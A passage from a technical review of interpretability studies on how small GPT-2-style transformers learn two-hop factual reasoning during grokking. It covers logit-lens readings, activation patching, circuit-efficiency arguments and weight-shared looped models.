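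The high MRR of b is less informative than it looks, because b is also the correct next token after h and r1 in a single fact. The states at r1 can't depend on r2, which comes later, and the model completes more than 99 percent of single facts correctly. S[8, r1] must therefore decode to b, regardless of how the model handles two-hop queries.

Although b doesn't have to appear three layers earlier, at S[5, r1], it will probably be readable there too if the model retrieves single facts in its lower layers. A model that had memorized every two-hop answer and never used b to produce any of them could show the same curve.

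Wang and colleagues think the model was in roughly this condition before grokking. They conclude from an intervention described below that the model mostly went straight from the combination of h, r1 and r2 to t.

### What it means to delay the second relation

The MRR of r2 at first seems odd to track, since r2 is the input token at that position, and in GPT-2 the lens returns the input token before any layer has run. Why would r2 be hard to read at layer 5 and become easier later in training?

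A likely explanation is that a memorizing model can start retrieving t right away. Its first layers can bring h and r1 to the position of r2, and the next ones can use all three tokens to look up the stored answer. By layer 5, several candidate answers may already have high logits. If r2 has a logit of 3 and ten entities have reached 4, r2 is at rank 11 and its reciprocal rank is about 0.09, even though no layer has removed anything from the state.

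The model can't look up the second fact, (b, r2, t), until it has found b. It finds b by about layer 5, so the lower layers need to do little at the position of r2 except preserve the relation. Wang and colleagues call this "delaying" the processing of r2. On this account, r2 would be easy to read at layer 5 in an untrained network, because its layers add little, then harder to read while the model memorizes, and easy to read again after grokking. Wang and colleagues describe only the last of these changes.

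The paper also describes the change as a growing r2 component in the state, but ranks can't establish that. In the example, r2 would also return to first place if the logits of the ten entities fell below 3 and its own logit stayed the same. Both a growing r2 component and falling logits for the other entities fit the idea that the lower layers no longer contribute to computing t at this position.

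*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a matching pattern across layers in a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. At the position of r2, the probability of r2 starts to fall at layer 6, the same layer where the probability of t starts to rise. The model seems to keep the relation at that position until the second lookup begins.

### Replacing a state to see what depends on it

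Wang and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find out which states the answer depends on. To test S[5, r1], they ran each query again with r1 replaced by another random relation, chosen so that the answer was no longer t. They then inserted S[5, r1] from that run into the normal run and checked whether the answer was still t. The causal strength of a state, from 0 to 1, is the share of queries whose answer changes. They measured it for all three positions in layers 1 to 7, each time changing the input token at the tested state's position.

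At the start of grokking, S[5, r1] had very little effect on the answer, although b was already easy to read there. The effect grew much larger during grokking, and did so smoothly from checkpoint to checkpoint, so the new mechanism seems to have taken over gradually.

The early result makes sense if the model was memorizing. Its lower layers would already have copied the necessary information from h and r1 to the position of r2, so a replacement at layer 5 would come too late to change the answer. After grokking, the upper layers take their information from the position of r1, so the replacement does change the answer.

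This score counts any change of answer, including changes that occur because the replaced state disrupts the computation. A stricter test would choose a new relation that leads to a bridge b′ that also has the relation r2, and check whether the model gives the answer that follows from b′. Without that test, the tracing shows that the answer depends on S[5, r1], but not that it depends on b in particular. The model's success on unseen II queries provides much of the missing evidence. Because the links are random, the model can't reliably answer these queries without identifying b somewhere, and S[5, r1] is a state that affects the answer and from which b can be read.

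### The circuit

Wang and colleagues combined these results into a circuit, the set of states and connections through which the model computes its answer. They started with nine states, one for each of the three positions at layers 0, 5 and 8, and removed those that did not contribute.

| Removed | Reason |
|---|---|
| S[8, h] and S[8, r1] | No layer is left to carry their content to the position of r2 |
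| S[5, h] | It has little effect on the answer after grokking |
| Connections from h and r1 to S[5, r2] | Changing h or r1 in the input does not affect the readout of r2 there |

Six states remain. The inputs h and r1 lead to S[5, r1], which holds b. The input r2 leads to S[5, r2], which still holds r2. Both layer-5 states lead to S[8, r2], which holds t. The first hop therefore happens in the layers up to 5, and the second in later layers.

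The last row of the table is the weakest step because the method counts a state as changed only if its top word changes. S[5, r2] could keep r2 as its top word and still carry traces of h and r1, perhaps left over from memorization. One could check by taking S[5, r2] from a run with a different h but the same r2 and inserting it into the normal run. If the circuit is complete, the answer should still be t.

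All 300 queries came from the training set, and the model had already memorized their answers. It could have kept recalling them, so finding the two-hop circuit on these queries suggests that the circuit replaced memorization and was not just added for new queries.

### Why combining facts replaces memorizing them

A model with perfect training accuracy has no mistakes left to correct, but training still changes it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the quantity that training minimizes:

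loss = prediction loss + α × ½ ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and α sets the strength of weight decay. The prediction loss keeps falling as the right answer's logit grows, so it pushes the weights to become larger even when every answer is already correct, while weight decay shrinks them. If two circuits give the same answers, training gradually favors the one that produces a large logit with smaller weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

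"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" argues that grokking needs three conditions: one circuit generalizes while another only memorizes, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and the model learns it more slowly. In the paper's simulation, both circuits were fixed lookup tables and training adjusted only their strengths. Grokking appeared when all three conditions held. When the generalizing table was less efficient, test loss stayed high. When both tables strengthened at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss, with no delay.

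Wang and colleagues apply this to their model by counting the facts that each circuit has to store. The memorizing circuit stores all the single facts and all the two-hop training answers. The generalizing circuit stores all the single facts in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, a second copy of those that appear as second hops. Only ID facts appear as second hops, so this circuit stores at most 40,000 + 38,000 = 78,000 facts. The table gives these counts for four of the training sets.

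| Entities | φ | Stored by memorizing | Stored by combining (at most) | Memorizing ÷ combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.6 | 176,800 | 78,000 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 9.0 | 382,000 | 78,000 | 4.9 |
| 2,000 | 18.0 | 724,000 | 78,000 | 9.3 |
| 10,000 | 9.0 | 1,910,000 | 390,000 | 4.9 |

A higher φ makes memorizing relatively less efficient, which fits the faster generalization. Adding entities raises both counts by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, which fits the finding that the number of entities makes little difference. Wang and colleagues also tried weight decay of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and the model generalized faster with stronger decay, as expected from the argument.

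The model has far more capacity than it needs to memorize the answers, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why it switches to combining facts. Earlier work on storing facts found that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter. A GPT-2 with 8 layers of this width has about 57 million weights in its layers, enough for about 113 million bits at that rate. Naming one of 2,000 entities takes 11 bits, so memorizing all 382,000 answers at φ = 9.0 takes about 4 million bits.

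Wang and colleagues present their result on the number of entities as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size, above which a model groks. Varma and colleagues had derived such a threshold from efficiency and confirmed predictions based on it. For example, a grokked network went back to memorizing when they continued training it on a much smaller dataset.

The two results conflict less than this suggests. Varma and colleagues assume that a generalizing circuit handles new examples without storing anything more, so extra data adds only to what the memorizing circuit must store. This assumption fails when new examples introduce new entities, because both circuits then have to store more facts. In both cases, the outcome depends on the relative efficiency of the two circuits, and dataset size matters only if it changes that relative efficiency.

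### Two tests of the storage argument

Counting facts is only a stand-in for measuring the size of the weights, which Wang and colleagues did not do separately for each circuit. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested the count another way in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. They trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions such as "What was Bob's mother's boss?" about up to 250,000 invented people, and checked which storage scheme best matched a capacity of 2 bits per parameter.

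With 1,000 people and 17 relations, and leaving out names and other details, the schemes differ widely:

| Scheme | Answers stored | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact once, used for both hops | 17,000 | 170,000 | 85,000 |
| Each fact twice, once per hop | 34,000 | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Every two-hop answer separately | 289,000 | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

The results fitted a model that stores each fact twice far better than they fitted the alternatives, which supports the two copies in Wang and colleagues' circuit. This evidence is indirect because it assumes that the model stores 2 bits per parameter, but the same kind of model reached only about 1.6 on single-fact questions.

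Johnston and colleagues also found a case where training never reached the more efficient solution. They cut the number of relations to 4, so that improving a two-hop answer reduced the total loss 2.5 times as much as improving a single fact by the same amount. Some small models then memorized two-hop answers separately, learned hardly any single facts and failed on every kind of held-out query, even though combining facts would have given them a lower loss. Johnston and colleagues suspect that these models had no spare capacity to learn the single facts without first giving up memorized answers. Wang and colleagues' model had plenty of spare capacity, which may be one reason it switched to combining facts.

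In these experiments, trained linear probes did not clearly separate the models that combined facts from those that memorized answers, because the bridge entity was no easier to recover from the models that combined facts. In Wang and colleagues' model, the bridge entity was readable both before and after the model changed methods. Whether the bridge entity is readable is therefore a poor test of which method a model uses.

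A late rise in accuracy is also a poor test. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of data with transformers whose layers share weights. In one run they added queries in which every OOD fact appeared as the second hop but never as the first. Accuracy on OO queries rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the lens did not show the correct bridge in the middle layers.

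That alone could mean that the model stored the bridge in a form the lens can't read. But when He and colleagues fine-tuned this model on new facts, it memorized them and could not combine them with old ones. Models with a readable bridge could combine new facts with old ones, at least when the new fact came first. This difference makes it more likely that the first model had found another way to answer.

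### Names made of two tokens

Wang and colleagues repeated the two-hop experiment with entities that had a first and a last name, one token each. In the most ambiguous version, 40 entities shared each first name and 40 shared each last name. The model still learned to answer unseen II queries, but it learned more slowly when more entities shared a name.

The lens is of limited use here because the token after h and r1 is the first name of b, so a high rank for it still leaves 40 possible entities. The last name comes one position later, so the lens may not show it at r1 even if the state contains it. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe on S[5, r1] to predict the last name of b. The probe's accuracy improved throughout grokking and was perfect by the end.

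This is better evidence of an intermediate step than the lens curve for one-token names. To complete a single fact, the model only has to predict the first name at r1, and it can predict the last name once the first is in the text. In a two-hop query the bridge never appears in the text, so the model needs to represent both names internally to identify the entity. The last name becomes fully decodable over the same period that the model learns to use b. A probe can still decode information that a model doesn't use, and Wang and colleagues did not report causal tracing for this version.

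### Comparing two values

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare entities, such as by saying whether one person is younger than another. There were 1,000 entities and 20 attributes, and each attribute had 20 possible values. Each query gave two entities, e1 and e2, and an attribute, a. The answer was one of three labels for that attribute, such as "younger", "contemporary" and "older" for age. The model again generalized long after it had fitted its training data, but this time it also succeeded with OOD facts.

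The lens readings and causal tracing pointed to a different circuit. By layer 5 the model has retrieved the first entity's value at e1 and the second entity's at e2. The upper layers compare the two values and choose among the labels, which they take from S[7, a]. Because the two lookups run in parallel, the lower layers can handle both, and the model doesn't need a second copy of the facts in the upper layers.

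In the comparison task, the MRRs of both values rose gradually during grokking, whereas the bridge entity in the two-hop task was easy to read from the start. Token order probably explains the difference. In a two-hop query, h and r1 appear exactly as they do in a single fact, so learning single facts already trains the model to predict the bridge entity at r1. In the comparison task, Wang and colleagues write single facts as entity, attribute, value, but queries put the attribute first, so learning single facts doesn't train the model to produce a value at e1 or e2. The rise in the values' MRRs is therefore harder to explain as ordinary next-token prediction. In causal tracing, the effect of S[5, e1] on the answer also grew over the same period.

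Mean reciprocal rank doesn't suit the labels, because S[7, a] should show all three of them. Even a perfect readout would give them reciprocal ranks of 1, 0.5 and 0.33, which average only 0.61. Wang and colleagues used recall at 3 instead and found that the state encoded the labels throughout grokking, but how strongly the answer depended on that state changed. The attribute is the first token of the query, so S[7, a] can't depend on the entities. With 20 attributes, there are at most 20 different readouts per checkpoint, however many queries go into the average.

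In a harder version, the training data included no attribute values for the OOD entities, only some comparisons between them and ID entities. To compare two OOD entities, the model had to connect them through ID entities whose values were in the training data. It reached 99.3 percent accuracy, and Wang and colleagues found the same circuit as before. When they prompted the model for the missing values, it gave most of them correctly. This supports the lens reading without relying on the lens, since the model can also output the values that the circuit is supposed to compare.

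### Failed queries with both parts readable

In the two-hop task, Wang and colleagues checked the same two hidden states on OO queries, which the model never learned to answer. S[5, r1] encoded b and S[5, r2] encoded r2, as they did for ID facts.

The bridge is readable, as before, because the model learned (h, r1, b) as a single fact. The relation is readable because the lower layers now preserve it at its own position, whichever fact it belongs to. The model therefore has both inputs for the second lookup at layer 5, but its accuracy is zero.

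Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the upper layers. No training query used an OOD fact as its second hop, so nothing in training led the model to store copies of these facts in those layers. When they made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, the model eventually learned to answer OO queries, though much more slowly than II queries.

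## The same task with finer controls: a readable entity before the model can reason with it

The model never learned to answer the queries in Wang and colleagues' OOD test. Every query combined two OOD facts, so it was impossible to tell from the score which hop had failed. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with separate tests for the II, OI, IO and OO combinations. They kept the earlier design of the data and the model. At each stage of training, they also compared whether the bridge entity b was readable with whether the model could reason with it.

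### Three phases of learning

In phase I, the model memorizes the single facts and the two-hop training queries but answers very few new queries. In phase II, it learns to answer unseen II queries, which is the grokking that Wang and colleagues described. In phase III, which takes longer still, it gradually learns to answer OI queries, whose first fact it has seen only on its own. Accuracy on IO and OO queries never rises. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found the same order in a separate training run, with OI accuracy ending above 80 percent.

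The finer split explains why the earlier study found no OOD success. A model that always fails the second hop on OOD facts scores zero on OO queries, however well it handles the first. OO queries are also a small share of the OOD cases. An entity has on average about 19 ID facts and one OOD fact, which gives roughly 38,000 possible OI queries, 38,000 IO queries and only 2,000 OO queries. Wang and colleagues trained their model for so long that it may well have learned some OI queries too, but their tests would not have shown it.

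### Moving a bridge from one query to another

To find where the model holds b, Ye and colleagues use cross-query semantic patching, in which they move a hidden state from one query into another and look for one particular new answer. They needed a stricter test than Wang and colleagues' causal tracing, which counted any change of answer.

Their model works with meaningless symbols, but familiar names make the logic easier to follow. Take these two queries:

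- Source: (Imagine, performer, spouse). The bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.
- Target: (Superstition, singer, mother). The bridge is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

The test runs the source query and saves the state at "performer" after layer 5. It then runs the target query, replaces the state at "singer" after layer 5 with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the saved state represents John Lennon in a form the model can use, the model should name Lennon's mother, Julia, who is not the answer to either query.

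| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Lula | The model did not use the moved state |
| Yoko Ono | The moved state already held the source query's final answer |
| Julia Lennon | The moved state supplied the bridge, and the model applied "mother" to it |
| Anyone else | The swap disrupted the computation |

Only the third outcome counts as a success. The test requires a pair of queries in which the source's bridge has the target's second relation. Each entity has only a tenth of the relations, so about one random pair in ten would qualify. With 2,000 entities to choose from, the test is very unlikely to succeed by chance.

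Ye and colleagues tried the swap on many pairs at every layer and position. It worked mainly at the position of r1 in the middle layers, and they chose S[5, r1] as their reference point. This matches the circuit Wang and colleagues had found.

In phase I, the swap almost never worked at any layer or position. In phase II it worked for bridges from ID facts, and in phase III it also worked for bridges from OOD facts. The successful swaps are much better evidence that the answer depends on b itself than the earlier tracing was, because the model applies a new relation to the entity it receives.

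Ye and colleagues did not report the swap for OOD bridges in phase II, when the model can reason with ID bridges but not yet with OOD ones. A related test in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* provides much of the missing evidence. It replaces S[5, r1] in a training query with a state for the same entity taken from a different single fact. If the model represents the entity the same way in both contexts, the answer should not change. Early in training, it usually did. Replacements from ID facts began to preserve the answer as II accuracy rose, and replacements from OOD facts did so later, as OI accuracy rose. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model was not ignoring that position.

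### Reading the bridge in each phase

Ye and colleagues then decoded S[5, r1] in two ways. Immediate decoding is the plain logit lens. Full-run decoding, which is more like Patchscopes, inserts the state at the same position in a randomly chosen query, lets the remaining layers process it, and decodes the result. The table shows how often each method recovered b.

| Decoding method | Source of b | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
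|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | ID facts | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Immediate | OOD facts | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| Full run | ID facts | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Full run | OOD facts | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that decodability does not track reasoning, and the evidence for this is strong for ID bridges. The lens could already read 92.1 percent of them in phase I, when the model failed on nearly all unseen II queries and the swap test failed too. Between phases I and II, readability rose by less than 7 points while II accuracy went from very low to nearly perfect, so the model had not been failing for lack of a readable b.

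The OOD figures are less clear. The paper reports no significant difference in decoding success between ID and OOD bridges during phase II, when the model can answer II queries but not OI queries. This holds for the full-run figures, 99.9 against 98.6 percent, but with immediate decoding the gap is 17.5 points. That gap shrinks to 0.1 by phase III, when the model has learned OI queries. So on the plain logit lens, OOD bridges do become more readable as the model learns to reason with them.

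Even so, OI queries must require more than a readable bridge. Otherwise, the model should have answered most of them in phase II, when immediate decoding already recovered 81.3 percent of OOD bridges. This doesn't show that readability and reasoning are unrelated. The figures also come from only three stages of training, so they can't show whether the last OOD bridges became readable just before or just after the model learned to use them.

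The two methods probably give different results because full-run decoding gives the model three more layers to turn the state into a word. An OOD bridge may be present at layer 5 in a form that the upper layers can convert at the position of r1 but that the unembedding matrix can't yet decode. Neither method reproduces a two-hop query, where attention carries information from r1 to the position of r2.

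Results differ somewhat on how early b becomes readable. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the lens did not yet show b clearly after 3,000 steps, although the probability of the answer t was already substantial. That paper plots probabilities, and a token can be the top word in most readouts while its average probability is still modest, so the two results may be compatible. Either way, the model was producing t before b was clearly readable, which suggests memorization.

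In Wang and colleagues' lens curves, b was near the top throughout, and the main change was the rise of r2. Ye and colleagues later found the same for b, but they did not decode r2 at S[5, r2], so their study leaves open whether the readability of r2 tracks reasoning.

### The shared prefix

The bridge, b, is readable this early because a single fact and a two-hop query both begin with h and r1. The model therefore computes the same state at r1 for both, and it learns from single facts to output b there.

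Ye and colleagues use the same argument to explain why single facts speed up learning. A model trained only on two-hop queries still learned to answer unseen II queries, but considerably later than one that also saw the ID facts. They argue that single facts restrict the states at r1 to a region from which the model can output the right entity, so the model has a smaller space to search for a form of b that works in two-hop queries.

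To test this, they removed some ID facts from the single-fact training data but kept the two-hop queries that relied on them. Suppose the model never sees "Imagine, performer, John Lennon", but does see "Imagine, performer, spouse, Yoko Ono" and other queries that start the same way. It also sees another single fact that ends in John Lennon, such as "Jealous Guy, singer, John Lennon". When they later gave the model "Imagine, performer", it could answer "John Lennon".

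The two-hop queries must have taught the model that "Imagine, performer" behaves like other descriptions of the same person, and the remaining single facts supplied his name. For these facts, which the model never trained on individually, the ability to name b emerged at the same time as the ability to answer unseen II queries. This suggests that the poor match between the two abilities for ordinary ID facts comes from training directly on b as the next token. A researcher who wants the readability of b to be informative can hold out some single facts in this way.

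In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) found independent support for the role of single facts. They trained GPT-2-style models on 10,000 two-hop queries over 50 tokens. Without single facts, the model formed similar hidden states for descriptions with the same bridge, but the logit lens could not read the bridge from those states. The logit lens could read it when they added all 2,500 single facts.

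The first result is less surprising given how the model was trained. It used one random lookup table for the first hop and another for the second, and the bridges never appeared in its training data. Swapping the names of two bridges in both tables would leave every training query unchanged, so the model had no way to learn the names that the researchers were looking for. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the model with single facts used the same table for both hops. The first result still shows that a model can rely on an intermediate result that the lens can't name.

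### A bridge the model can use but not name

In Ye and colleagues' data, a model can in principle learn the names, since an entity that is the bridge in one query is the head or the answer in others. They used this to test whether bridges stay readable when little in the model's training requires it. They removed every ID fact from the single-fact data but kept the OOD facts and the two-hop training queries. The OOD facts ended in the same entities as the missing ID facts, so the model still learned to name those entities after some pairs of h and r1.

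They then gave the model the first two tokens of the missing ID facts. Early in training it completed some of them correctly, which suggests that it had begun to represent ID bridges in the form it used for OOD facts. Its accuracy at naming the bridges soon fell, while its accuracy on unseen II queries, which require reasoning with them, kept rising.

Ye and colleagues interpret this as a preference for representations that can't be decoded. A simpler explanation is that the training loss never rewarded the model for naming b after an ID pair, so nothing stopped those states from drifting away from the readable form. Ye and colleagues measured the output after the last layer and did not report lens readouts at layer 5, where b might still have been readable for a time.

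In another experiment, apparently with the same mix of training data, they tested OI queries on a model that had seen the OOD facts and the two-hop queries but no ID facts. Accuracy stayed near chance. The model couldn't reason with OOD bridges even though it had practised naming them, whereas it could reason with ID bridges but mostly couldn't name them.

### Measuring whether the states agree

Ye and colleagues looked for a measure that would follow reasoning more closely than decoding does. They start from a known bridge entity, collect S[5, r1] for the descriptions that lead to it, and check how closely the states agree. For each entity b, let c be the average of the states that come from ID facts. Then

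ID cohesion = average of cos(s, c) over the ID-derived states s

OOD alignment = average of cos(s′, c) over the OOD-derived states s′

where cos is cosine similarity, here between two vectors (0 if they are at right angles). They average both scores over all the entities.

A state can be readable but badly aligned. Suppose, for example, that each hidden state has two numbers, and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for John Lennon, (−1, 0) for Stevie Wonder and (0, −1) for Yoko Ono. Two ID facts about Lennon produce the states (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and an OOD fact produces (0.5, 1).

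| State | Lennon's logit | Wonder's logit | Ono's logit | Cosine with the ID average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID: (1, 0.2) | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.98 |
| ID: (1, −0.2) | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| OOD: (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.45 |

The lens ranks Lennon first in all three states. But if the upper layers learned the second hop only on states whose second number is close to zero, they may get the wrong result from the third state.

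In the trained model, the states for one randomly chosen entity were scattered in phase I. The ID-derived states formed a cluster in phase II, and the OOD-derived states joined it in phase III. The scores showed the same pattern across all entities. ID cohesion rose with accuracy on II queries, and OOD alignment rose later, with accuracy on OI queries.

This change in alignment may also explain why immediate decoding of OOD bridges improved in phase III. The lens could already read nearly all the ID-derived states, so OOD-derived states that moved towards them would have become easier to read.

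Cohesion compares each state with an average that includes that state, so it is above zero even for unrelated states. With 19 states of equal length, all at right angles to one another, it would be 1/√19, or about 0.23. Alignment is not inflated in this way. Both scores would also be high if all the model's hidden states pointed in roughly the same direction, whatever entity they represented. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the average similarity of states with different bridges from that of states with the same bridge. They also found clusters in models that had learned two-hop queries, and confirmed by patching that the clustered states affected the answer.

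### Clustering is not enough

Cohesion and II accuracy rose together in the 8-layer model, but not in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much larger model that Ye and colleagues trained on the same data. Its ID cohesion levelled off early while II accuracy rose only gradually, so the model represented bridge entities consistently before it had learned to use them. Ye and colleagues conclude that clustering is necessary for two-hop reasoning but not sufficient, because the model must also learn the second hop.

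The paper's second example is three-hop queries, but it describes those results inconsistently. According to the main text, cohesion settled well before accuracy rose, but according to an appendix, the two rose together, so the larger model is better evidence.

OI queries are a cleaner test of what clustering contributes. By phase III the model has already learned the second hop for ID facts, so it mainly lacks a usable bridge from the OOD fact. OOD alignment should then follow OI accuracy closely, and it did in both models. In the larger one, the two rose and fell together during training, which is harder to explain as a coincidence of timing than a shared upward trend would be.

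The case for necessity is weaker because it rests mostly on the two scores rising and falling together. Chang and colleagues offer a partial counterexample from a different task, in which r1 affected the second hop directly as well as through b. After very long training on most of the possible queries, their model answered 96 percent of unseen ones correctly, but states with the same b clustered together only when r1 was also the same. In Ye and colleagues' task, r1 has no further role once the model knows b, so one shared representation is the natural solution there, but a model can carry an intermediate result in other ways.

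OOD bridges join the ID clusters only if ID facts are common enough. Ye and colleagues kept the total number of single facts fixed and varied the share that were ID. With 80 percent ID facts, alignment and OI accuracy both rose. With 50 or 30 percent, both stayed low, although the model still learned II queries. An entity would be the bridge for about 16 ID facts at 80 percent, 10 at 50 percent and 6 at 30 percent. The experiment doesn't show whether alignment and accuracy stayed low because the clusters were smaller or because there were more OOD facts outside them. A longer run might also have reached phase III.

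Ye and colleagues call the success on OI queries "illusory" because of this dependence on ID facts. They argue that the model has not learned to apply the first hop to OOD facts in general, but benefits from representations that ID facts happened to shape. That seems too harsh, because in phase III they could move a bridge from an OOD fact into another query and get the answer that followed from that bridge. The model was therefore carrying out both hops with a fact it had never been trained to combine with another.

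## Why the second step fails on facts not practised in combination

In these experiments, the model never learns to combine the two facts in an IO query, even though it has practised the first in other two-hop queries and can complete the second on its own. For example, suppose it has seen "John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono" only as a single fact but has practised Lennon's other facts as second hops. It can then answer (Imagine, performer, birthplace) but not (Imagine, performer, spouse).

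In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using the same kind of 8-layer model and data as Wang and colleagues. After 3.5 million training steps, the model's accuracy on IO and OO queries was still near chance.

Practising a fact as the first hop doesn't help a model use it as the second. Ye and colleagues trained a model on some facts alone and as first hops, but never as second hops. The model failed on queries that needed those facts as second hops and did as well as before on all the others.

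The failure also occurs in ordinary English. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with extra text that combined facts about some of them. The best of nine versions correctly answered 76 percent of two-hop questions about the people in the extra text and 1 percent of those about everyone else, although it correctly answered 82 percent of single-fact questions about the second group.

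### The change after layer 5

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of b at the position of r1, and the probabilities of r2 and t at the position of r2, through the layers of the trained model. By layer 5, b is highly probable. From layer 6 onwards, the probability of r2 falls and that of t rises. They therefore treated layer 5 as the boundary between the two hops, taking S[5, r1] to represent the bridge and S[5, r2] the relation.

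The fall in r2's probability is weak evidence by itself that the second lookup has begun, because a rise in t's logit lowers that probability even if r2's own logit stays the same. The rise of t is better evidence.

After 3,000 steps, the curves differed from those of the final model, with t already fairly probable but b not yet clear. By 100,000 steps they matched, with t rising from layer 6. At that stage the model was learning to answer new II queries, and the gains on OI queries came later. The curves had therefore settled before the model could use bridges from OOD facts, and they did not indicate that it would learn OI queries but not IO queries.

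### Exchanging two states for the same entity

The lens reading led to the test described earlier, which replaces S[5, r1] with a state for the same entity from another fact. In a training query such as (Imagine, performer, birthplace), the replacement could be the state that follows "Jealous Guy, singer", whose answer is also John Lennon. If the two states are interchangeable, the answer to the query should still be Liverpool.

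Zhang and colleagues also replaced S[5, r2] with the relation's state from another query with a different answer. Without this replacement, an early model could have passed the test by memorization, because the answer might already have formed at r2 by layer 5.

Across checkpoints, exchanges with ID facts began to work as II accuracy rose, and exchanges with OOD facts only later, as OI accuracy rose.

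In their circuit, Wang and colleagues assumed that S[5, r2] supplies only the relation, but their method could have missed traces of h and r1 there. The replacement at r2 also helps to test this assumption, because a model that still answers correctly with the relation's state from another query doesn't need such traces.

This test suggests that IO queries fail at the second hop. By the end of training, the upper layers can use a state for Lennon even if it comes from a fact the model never practised combining. In an IO query, the state comes from a practised first fact, but the upper layers still fail to retrieve Lennon's spouse.

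### What the upper layers do with a single fact

Learning "John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono" as a single fact doesn't prepare the upper layers to use it. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this is because the lower layers do all the retrieval. If they have already retrieved Yoko Ono by layer 5, the upper layers only have to pass that answer on to the output.

To test this, they collected the hidden states at the relation's position for many single facts and fitted a matrix W so that

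state after layer 8 ≈ W × state after layer 5

When applied to facts left out of the fit, W predicted the final states almost perfectly. A matrix fitted to other facts can't contain the answer to a new one, so the answer must already have been in the state at layer 5.

The same kind of fit was clearly worse for two-hop queries at the position of r2, and it improved in later layers. The fit was bound to be poor because S[5, r2] holds mainly the relation, and "birthplace" alone doesn't determine a city. No function of that state, linear or nonlinear, could predict the answer reliably. The result shows that necessary information arrives from another position after layer 5, but not what kind of operation then uses it. It therefore doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the second hop requires a nonlinear operation, such as attention, to bring in the bridge.

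Another experiment blocked attention in three consecutive layers at a time. For single facts, it stopped the relation from attending to the entity before it. For two-hop queries, it stopped the second relation (r2) from attending to the first (r1).

| Query | Attention blocked in lower layers | Attention blocked in layers 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Large loss of accuracy | Minor loss |
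| Two-hop query | Almost no effect | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

Blocking alone doesn't rule out that the feed-forward blocks in layers 6 to 8 complete the lookup, using information that attention has already brought to the relation's position. The linear fit makes that unlikely, because one fixed matrix couldn't look up facts that weren't used to fit it.

Together, these tests support the following explanation. Single facts train the upper layers to convert a finished answer into an output, but two-hop queries require those layers to fetch the bridge from the position of r1 and apply r2 to it. The II queries in training teach the upper layers to do this for ID facts, but nothing teaches them to do it for OOD facts because the lower layers already complete those facts correctly.

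The upper layers can apply Lennon's other relations to the same bridge state, and the model fails only on the OOD fact. Because the facts are random, the others don't help it infer the missing one. Zhang and colleagues describe this as upper layers that learn mapping instead of reasoning, but that wording suggests that the layers lack a general skill.

### Teaching the upper layers with hidden states

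If the explanation is right, the upper layers should be able to use an OOD fact once they have learned it from the kind of input they receive in a two-hop query. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the fully trained model in repeated rounds:

1. Continue ordinary training for a while, so that the model keeps its existing abilities.
2. Run the two-hop training queries, and collect a layer-5 state for every entity from the position of r1 and for every relation from the position of r2.
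3. For each OOD fact (b, r2, t), feed the states for b and r2 directly into layer 6, and train layers 6 to 8 to output t.

Accuracy on both IO and OO queries rose substantially. The whole procedure took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training. Zhang and colleagues still count the extra stage as a drawback.

This training included no two-hop queries built from OOD facts, but its inputs were almost exactly what layer 6 receives during an IO query, so the procedure amounts to practising the second hop by itself. Its success shows that the upper layers can learn the lookup from states for b and r2 alone, but not that they could have transferred the knowledge from ordinary single facts.

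### Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers

Another remedy is to make layers 5 to 8 use the same weights as layers 1 to 4. The model is then a looped transformer, which runs one block of four layers twice. Anything the block learns about a single fact for use on the first pass is also available on the second.

Wang and colleagues tested this earlier with 12.6 two-hop training queries per ID fact, and their model learned OO queries long after II queries. Zhang and colleagues used 7.2 queries per fact and tested all four combinations. They also trained models based on Llama, a more recent design, and repeated the experiment with facts from Wikidata written in natural language.

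| Looped model and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, natural language | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, natural language | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The improvement on IO queries is large. The exact improvement on OO and OI queries is uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives only 60 and 80 percent for the shared-weight model. Depth also matters, since a looped model with only four layers in total reached about 10 percent on OO queries.

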